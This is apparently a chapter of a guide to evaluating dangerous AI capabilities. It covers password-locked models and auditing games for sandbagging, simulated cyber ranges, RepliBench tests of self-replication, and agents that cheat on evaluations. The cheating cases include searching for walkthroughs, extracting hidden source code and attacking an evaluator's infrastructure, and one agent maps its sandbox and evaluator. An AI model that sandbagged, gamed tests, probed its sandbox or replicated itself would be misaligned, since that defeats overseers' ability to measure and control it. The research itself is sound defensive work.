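When a better scaffold raises a score, the evaluator learns that the old score was too low, but not how close the new one is to the model's best. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose ability they already know, training it to hide that ability, and seeing how much of it an evaluator's methods recover. No other evidence on elicitation can be checked against an answer known in advance.

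### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated a much weaker one. The researchers could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, and they judged each elicitation method by how much of that ability it recovered without the password.

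They say that a model *exhibits* a capability when it performs a task well, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. A capability is *hidden* from evaluators who don't know which prompt would bring it out.

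The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer gives the model much less to learn from than a worked solution.

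Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics also restored performance on the others, and this mostly held even when each branch had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance on the locked ones. An evaluator with only harmless examples may therefore fail to recover a hidden dangerous ability.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own hidden level, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

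Evaluators who can't write good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can still recognise a good answer. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks. It worked much less well on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few right answers to reward. A model locked to produce random text did not improve at all. More recently, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can train models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on benign worked examples quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

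*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, tried a wider range of methods on password-locked models. These included putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model not to refuse, fine-tuning it on the task, and *steering* it (changing its internal activations as it runs). According to a summary by Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning was generally the most effective.

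Some of the models in *The Elicitation Game* had also undergone *circuit breaking*, extra training that makes the concealment affect a model's internal activations as well as its answers. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses models of the same kind and assumes that circuit breaking makes them harder to unlock. Steering failed on the circuit-broken models, which gives the assumption some support, but fine-tuning still worked.

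### AISI's auditing game

In all these experiments, the people trying to recover a hidden ability knew that the model had one, whereas an evaluator with a new model does not know whether it does. UK AISI and the research group FAR.AI therefore ran a game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

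Two of the five models were sandbagging. To prove it, the red team had to show that giving each one a password, which contained no help with the task, raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were benign models that could have harmless quirks, such as switching languages mid-answer, but could score no more than five points below the models they came from.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which training was allowed. After the game, both teams investigated further methods, now knowing which models were which. In all, the study covered ten methods:

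| Type | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Missed one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
| Black box | Trying other prompts and looking for large gains | Benign models often gained as much |
| Black box | Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it gives itself away | Did not separate the two groups |
| White box | Deception probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations | Pointed to one sandbagger, but benign quirks also set them off |
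| White box | Sandbagging probes, trained on examples of sandbagging (after the game) | About as useful as deception probes |
| White box | Fuzzing, or adding noise to the model's weights (after the game) | Scores rose slightly more where models were sandbagging, but not reliably |
| White box | Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can interpret (after the game) | Found some suspicious features, but their meaning was unclear |
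| Training | Fine-tuning on a demonstration from the same test | Restored full performance, but also raised some benign scores |
| Training | Fine-tuning on a demonstration from a different test | Worked on the model that sandbagged broadly, but not on the selective one |
| Training | Training the model not to refuse harmful requests | Recovered nothing |

In each phase, the blue team flagged one of the two sandbaggers. It also wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase and two of the three in the second.

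Training access left the blue team's hit rate unchanged but changed which model it caught. At first the team suspected Oak, which underperformed only on hacking exercises, and recommended Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, as the only model fit to deploy. With training access, it caught Cedar but became less suspicious of Oak.

These rates are far too uncertain to apply elsewhere. Even if the two sandbaggers had been a random sample, catching one of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues also say they cannot estimate detection rates. The blue team's stated confidence is hard to interpret because it had to report at least 90% confidence for every sandbagger to win, which probably encouraged exaggeration. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and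 raised no false alarms, so the results also depend on how hard the red team tries.

The most instructive false alarm was Yew, a copy of the small benign model that the blue team had for comparison, padded with extra layers that only made it look larger. The blue team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, partly because it expected more of a model that size. An evaluator who looks for scores below the trend of earlier models, as Redwood suggested, could make the same mistake about any model that is weaker than expected but not sandbagging.

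### What training recovered

Fine-tuning on the test itself was by far the best way to recover hidden performance. For each test, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem and trained the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar then performed better than it did with its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the hacking exercises, so it did not identify Oak as a model hiding its abilities. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

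Training against refusals, in contrast, raised neither sandbagger's score, and performance on most tests declined. A helpful-only model may therefore still be hiding abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, an earlier paper, had more success with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues suggest this was because its training examples were much closer to the tests. If they are right, the difference supports Redwood's advice to include some dangerous tasks in helpful-only training.

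Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing possible sandbagging through training instead of trying to detect it. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate score, though the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters because sandbagging could be a sign of other deception. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. Even with access, testers may be unable to produce a good demonstration of open-ended work such as research.

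### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Oak's gain of about 35 points is suspiciously large, because its password raised the same score by only 13. Training must have done more than undo the lock. It may have brought out skill that was hard to elicit even with the password, or taught Oak something new about the exercises. Part of the gain may also have been luck, because the method keeps whichever stage of training improves the test score most.

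The benign models, which had hidden nothing, improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Training most clearly taught a new skill in noughts and crosses, where the opponent always replied with the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the demonstration. After a single example, even benign models scored near 100%. A large gain from very little training therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

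The choice of training method doesn't settle whether training revealed an ability or created it, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behaviour it already had.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model absorbs in training. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, measured as the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. Let $L$ be the finished model's average error on new examples of the same kind. After $n$ examples, the *excess description length* is

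$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer, the loss from guessing at random among four options, and both end at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.5 after four examples, so it absorbs $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples and absorbs about 75 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first is much more likely to have had the ability before training.

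Donoway and colleagues develop the idea with proofs and toy models, and it would need testing on real elicitation before evaluators could rely on it. They discuss two complications. A single example can sometimes reveal most of a rule, as happened with noughts and crosses, and a model may improve quickly at first only because it has learned the answer format.

Several controls help to separate revealing from teaching, though none is conclusive:

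- *Test on different problems.* As with any tuning, this rules out gains from simple copying.
- *Train a comparison model in the same way.* If a similar model that is believed to hide nothing gains just as much, the gain is weak evidence of concealment. The benign models served this purpose in AISI's game.
- *Use demonstrations no better than the model's visible performance.* Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model they were imitating. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, and the demonstrations are unlikely to have taught the models the extra skill.
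- *Restrict what training can change.* *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) updates only a random fraction of a model's parameters and compares the result with full fine-tuning. An existing ability should lose less from the restriction than one the model has to learn. The method repeats the comparison with control models and control behaviours, since some behaviours are easier to learn than others.
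- *Look for the knowledge before training.* Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, check whether a model's private reasoning contains the right answer that its reply leaves out. If it does, the model is withholding the answer. If it doesn't, the model may lack the knowledge or may not have written it down.

The difference between uncovering a hidden ability and teaching a new one matters more under some threat models than others. If anyone can download the weights, an ability that can be taught with a single demonstration is nearly as worrying as an existing ability, because an attacker can run the same training. If users can only send prompts to the developer's servers, a score that includes newly taught skill may overstate what they could get from the model. Such a score could also lead an evaluator to accuse a developer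 or a model of hiding an ability that the model didn't have before the training.

### From planted to natural concealment

Concealment planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers. Models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models fine-tuned to hide it afterwards. They still needed few demonstrations, but the result suggests that concealment that developed throughout training would be harder to undo. The researchers had also trained their larger models specifically to do the hidden tasks well, which may have made those abilities easier to recover than naturally hidden ones.

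A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might perform well in training to avoid being changed, then hold back elsewhere, a strategy the password-locked models didn't have. Finke and colleagues argue more generally that recovering an ability from an easily unlocked model is little evidence that the same method would work on a more capable one. They therefore built models that resist elicitation better than earlier ones, though they don't claim that these models could withstand every method.

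Planted concealment may, however, be unusually hard to notice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and Bloom of the AISI team point out that their models did not have to work out when to underperform, because training had already settled it. A real sandbagger would probably have to reason about this, and an evaluator might see that reasoning. They also suspect that their sandbaggers were too similar to benign models that nobody had elicited properly, which would make the two hard to tell apart by any method. The game may therefore understate how well detection would work on real models, even if it overstates how well training would work.

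There is little direct evidence from real models to settle this. UK AISI searched records of its past tests, covering many models and tasks, for overt signs of sandbagging. It found none, although it found some *soft refusals*, in which a model avoids a task without openly declining. This is mildly reassuring about the models of the time, but the search could find only signs that were visible in the records, and the blue team found no such signs in Cedar's records.

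The hospital evaluator could apply these results if the developer allowed fine-tuning. The colleague who solved the test networks could write a few complete attacks on the tuning networks as demonstrations. The evaluator would fine-tune the new model and an older model of similar measured ability on these demonstrations in the same way, then test both on the networks kept for the final result. If both improved by 10 points, the most likely explanation would be that training had taught them something useful about the task. If only the new model improved sharply, the evaluator would need to investigate further. If neither improved, the new model would probably not have a hidden ability of the kind found in password-locked models, but it could still have one that a few demonstrations cannot bring out.

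## Results from simulated networks and replication tasks

Even a model that doesn't hide its abilities can be hard to judge from short tests, because serious harm usually takes many steps. To steal a company's research data, an intruder has to learn the layout of its network, obtain logins, move between machines and find the data, and each step depends on earlier ones. Evaluators can build a simulated network and let an agent attempt the whole attack. They can also divide a process into parts and test each separately, as AISI has done for self-replication.

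### From isolated puzzles to whole networks

In most hacking exercises, the agent has to exploit a weakness in one self-contained system, which usually contains little that the solution doesn't need. A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which an attack takes many steps. Most of the machines and files the agent finds there are irrelevant to its next step, though a login it finds early on may become useful hours later. If the agent crashes a service that it will need again, it also has to notice and either repair the damage or find another way.

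Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models that do well on individual tasks commonly fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. It seems more likely that they overestimate it, since a model that passes these tests but can't combine the tasks will look more dangerous than it is.

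AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 whose weights anyone can download, with earlier Claude models on isolated tasks and ranges. On isolated tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, which put it about four months behind the best models. On ranges, which test long attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than isolated tasks.

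As recently as 2025, models did badly even on separate parts of a range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October of that year, gives results for the first three of a range's nine flags, each tested in isolation. Models were improving at finding the easiest flag but still had low success rates on the other two.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published more results for The Last Ones than for any of its other ranges. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections, and the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. The agent starts with access to the network but, according to The Decoder, without any login. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which form nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. McFadyen and colleagues report that the original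 tests used a standard ReAct scaffold with common security-testing tools.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment. The attack has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

No model had finished either range before April 2026. The best model until then, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. A complete attack takes 32 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

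In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI had previously reported two of ten for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, and did not explain the change in its later post.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | True success rates compatible with the result |
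|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, which assume that the attempts were independent. They are so wide that the results give only a rough idea of the true success rates. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never finished, makes a real improvement more likely. Even a 7% success rate, the bottom of the range from 7% to 65%, could be enough for an attacker, since it means one success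 in about 14 attempts on average.

In long attacks, small differences in reliability per step also lead to large differences in completion rates. Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and that the agent had one try at each. Raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its chance of completing the whole attack, from 30% to 60%. This strengthens the case for the partial credit that AISI recommends.

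Real steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that an agent may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep planning for long enough, and that the number of completed steps doesn't show which. The cause matters to a developer because a better scaffold or a little human help might fix a planning problem more easily than a lack of skill.

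A difficult step also leaves everything after it untested. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the Cooling Tower range that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. The newer version finished the range within weeks of that report.

Both versions had the same name. AISI notes that a later version of an existing model can noticeably change estimates of what the best AI systems can do, so a developer that tests an early version can't assume the result applies to the version it releases.

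### What the undefended ranges left out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower lacked active defenders and defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for triggering security alerts. AISI inferred from the first results on The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own, once somebody had given it access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

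Defenders could make a large difference because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. An agent might complete 30% of its attacks on an undefended range. If defenders had an independent 1% chance of detecting and stopping it at each of the 32 steps, it would get past them about 72% of the time and complete about 22% of its attacks. At 5% per step, it would get past them only about 19% of the time and complete about 6%. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones can't be measured on undefended ranges.

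An evaluator could go back and count the actions that would have set off an alarm. That count would probably overstate how many alarms the agent would set off in a real attack, because nothing in the test gave it a reason to avoid detection. An agent that knew alarms could end its attack might avoid most of them by working more slowly, but only a test in which alarms have consequences can show whether it can.

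Tests with active defenders are harder to build. In a report from the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments now probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because AI capabilities have outgrown simpler settings. They add that these tests cost significantly more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A score of 30% against a defended network would therefore mean little without a description of the defenders. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own ranges and predicted that environments without defences would become too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

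### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for this range.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for suspicious activity. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the Windows systems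 in the research section and gave them no other guidance.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Even with so few runs, the lower end of the 95% interval for the success rate is above 70% for each Astra model. The Astra results are therefore much firmer evidence than three successes in ten, at least about success under the conditions of this test.

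Leaving out a planted route makes a range more realistic, because real companies don't arrange their weaknesses in a sequence for intruders to follow. It also leaves AISI without a reference solution, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone would not have shown whether anyone could break in. The Astra models' successes showed that it was possible. If no model solves a future range, the result will be harder to interpret unless human experts have already broken into that range.

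The test was also easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login, but they started roughly where an intruder already inside the network would. The results therefore show little about whether the models could have got past the outer defences. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test agents starting both outside and inside it.

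Help Net Security lists several other differences from a real company:

- Automated protection was running, but no security team or AI system responded to an attack.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because it did not work well with the virtual machines.
- The systems lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins.
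- It had no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that accumulate in most organisations.

The last of these could affect the score in either direction. Forgotten systems give an agent more irrelevant material to search through, but they are also often the easiest way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

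Haigh's judgement seems about right. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, so a security team would have had plenty of time to act. A company with no security team, or with one that works only office hours, is much closer to the conditions AISI tested.

Money would not be much of an obstacle for the hospital gang. The median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the gang's $2,000 budget would pay for about 11 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards would be a bigger obstacle, because they apply to public users, although AISI had switched them off for its tests. They may protect companies for only a limited time. Haigh expects openly downloadable models with comparable abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best models.

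AISI kept the agents offline for Zero Energy, although it had deliberately allowed internet access in its 122 range runs of July 2026. It also did not test how much the models would help a human attacker, who might succeed where an agent working alone gets stuck. The Zero Energy results could therefore understate what a skilled attacker with a model could do, though they probably overstate what the model could do against a security team.

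### Replication, one part at a time

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers and keeps it running without human help. Such a copy could be very hard to shut down. Evaluators can hardly test the whole process under fully real conditions, because success would leave an uncontrolled copy of the model on someone else's servers. AISI therefore created RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks published in 2025 that test the component skills.

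AISI's trends report tracks 11 of the 20 tasks over time. They cover four parts of replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it, and keeping that copy running. RepliBench's tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble installing a copy and keeping access to the computers it ran on.

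AISI warns that all the tasks are simpler than the real actions they represent, and that a model that succeeds on them may not succeed in reality. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged models of the time unlikely to replicate themselves under those conditions, and had no evidence of any model trying to do so spontaneously.

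### From working parts to a working whole

The rise from under 5% to over 60% is in the average success rate across the 11 tasks, which is different from a model's chance of replicating. A model that always solved seven of the tasks and never solved the other four would score 64%, but it could not replicate if every route to replication required one of those four.

Multiplying the success rates, as in the milestone method, also gives a figure far below 60%. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all four about 13% of the time. If the rates were instead 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, which also average 60%, the figure would be about 7%. These uneven rates are closer to what AISI found, since the later parts were harder.

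Perfect scores on the parts would not guarantee success either, because each component test starts from a position that the evaluators prepared. In a real attempt, the agent has to start each stage with whatever it produced in the one before. Let $s_i$ be the chance that it completes stage $i$ from a prepared start. Let $h_i$ be the chance that its own work then leaves it in a good enough position to begin the next stage. For four stages with one attempt at each, a simple model is

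$$P(\text{replication}) = s_1 h_1 s_2 h_2 s_3 h_3 s_4$$

Component tests measure only the $s$ terms. If an agent passes every component test every time, all four equal 1, but if each of the three handovers works only 70% of the time, the agent completes the whole process only $0.7^3$, or about 34%, of the time. A handover could fail because a payment provider closes an account the agent opened earlier, or because the agent has lost track of a password it needs. A test that supplies a working account and password would miss both problems.

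The full process can also be easier than scores on the separate stages suggest if, as with milestones, the agent keeps its progress after a failure or finds a way around a stage. If the handovers always worked and the agent had three independent tries at each stage, with a 60% chance per try, it would complete all four stages about 77% of the time. A model with openly available weights can download a copy of them, so obtaining the weights, the stage that best protects a closed model, would hardly slow it down. For these reasons, multiplying RepliBench scores gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk.

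In another benchmark, *SOCK*, Raizada and Chavarria (2025) count self-replication only if the model creates a functioning, running copy of itself and the replication can persist and occur in different computing environments. They grade models on separate scales for replication and persistence. The models they tested faced significant obstacles, including trouble retaining context and making decisions that involved several agents. An agent that has trouble retaining context may be unable to finish the whole process even if it scores well on the components.

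These results are from 2025, and models have since become much better at long attacks on ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and still succeeded, so losing track of earlier work is probably a much smaller obstacle than it was for the models in *SOCK*. Success on a simulated company network makes models' difficulties with replication in 2025 a poor basis for assuming that current models would fail, though it doesn't show that a model can pass identity checks or keep a copy running on rented servers.

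## When agents recognise or cheat the test

Even with the misconfigured router, the agents on Zero Energy had to hack their way into the research section. In other tests, agents have reached the scored result without doing the task, for example by finding the answer in the evaluator's files. An agent may also realise it is being tested and act differently as a result. Both problems arise because the environment is artificial. Most of the evidence about them comes from *transcripts*, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did.

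### What counts as cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action taken to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI does not use the word to imply that a model intends to deceive anyone. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman focus instead on the damage to the measurement. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluator built it.

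Some behaviour counts as cheating under only one of the two definitions. An agent that attacks the evaluator's server and finds nothing there has cheated by AISI's definition, but its score is still valid. An agent that copies an answer from the internet makes its score invalid, even if no stated rule forbade it.

Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling checks that its code would otherwise fail.

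### How often agents try it

AISI used a language model to search the transcripts of its hacking exercises for rule-breaking and found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Each of the five models it analysed tried to cheat without prompting. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

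These figures count only the cheating attempts that the monitor caught, so they are lower bounds on attempts, and they don't measure how often cheating worked. The ranking is also uncertain. If GPT-5.4's runs were independent, its true rate could be from about 11% to 18%, which makes it hard to distinguish from the other two OpenAI models. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real if AISI tested both about equally often. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

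CAISI searched its past transcripts for successes that came from cheating. It found them in at least 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and in 0.1% to 0.2% for each kind of cheating on a software benchmark. On an internal test of known vulnerabilities, the figure was 4.8%, because agents had crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Even a few per cent can matter, because if a model appeared to solve 30% of the tasks on such a test and 4.8% of its runs succeeded only by crashing the server, about one in six of its successes would be false.

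Very hard tasks seem to produce much more cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking challenges. OpenAI planted a second flag as a decoy in the surrounding infrastructure, which the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, compared with the 12.6% that AISI found on its ordinary exercises. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoy and solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time. The two tests differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of difficulty, but a model's cheating rate clearly varies with the test.

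### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, cheating made one of the best-known measures of AI progress almost unusable when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which is like AISI's 80% horizon but based on tasks that the model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the tasks take a skilled person ten hours, not that the agent works for that long, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR's suite has more than 100 software tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

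METR estimates the horizon from results on all of these tasks, but a simplified case shows how the treatment of cheating affects it. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at tasks that take people 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in six, fails honestly in six and cheats in eight. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 6 in 20, or 30%, and the horizon is below 16 hours. If the evaluator discards the eight runs, the rate is 6 in 12, or 50%, and the horizon is about 16 hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the rate is 14 in 20, or 70%, and the horizon is above 16 hours, where the evaluator may have no tasks and can only extrapolate.

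METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol were as follows:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The agent could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard the runs | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The agent would have done as well in these runs as in the rest |
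| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable | The agent could have done the task honestly |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It may also bias the estimate upwards, because if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck, the remaining runs come disproportionately from tasks they can do.

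If METR caught all the cheating, the estimate for honest work should lie between the first and last rows, but that range is too wide to be much use. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

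Counting cheating as failure is a fair way to compare models' honest work, but it can underestimate what a model is capable of. The 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and a developer could wrongly take that as evidence that the new model needed no stronger safeguards.

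METR instead relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and some benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is plausible, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurements would have been. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

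### When the shortcut is the danger

Whether a shortcut should count against an agent depends on the threat model. Downloading a walkthrough or taking the flag from a leftover set-up file should count against the agent, because neither would help on a real hospital's network.

Crashing a server is harder to classify. It wouldn't help the gang in the hospital example, who need to copy patient records, but it would be enough for someone who wanted to disrupt the hospital. For that threat, CAISI's 4.8% would count as genuine successes.

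In other cases, the shortcut is more worrying than the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's extraction of hidden source code shows some ability to find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around it, which is close to the harm that evaluators fear from an agent acting outside its developer's control. The extraction is not evidence that the model could do the software task it was avoiding.

AISI describes a more serious example, from a hacking exercise that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The usual scoring would give this run a zero, recording only that the model failed to solve the exercise.

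When an agent cheats, evaluators need to record whether it completed the task by a route that would also work against the real target. They also need to record what it did instead, who that could have harmed and what skill it required. Running the task again with the loophole closed is the most direct way to find out whether the agent could also have completed it without cheating.

### What a sandboxed agent can learn about its evaluator

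An agent can notice that its surroundings are artificial without cheating. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment from April 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI put it in a sandbox, blocked network access except for the internal connections it used to reach language models, and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there.

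The agent identified AISI by name from traces in the network configuration. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the settings, and worked out the cloud provider, the hardware and part of the internal architecture. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was being tested. AISI tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information.

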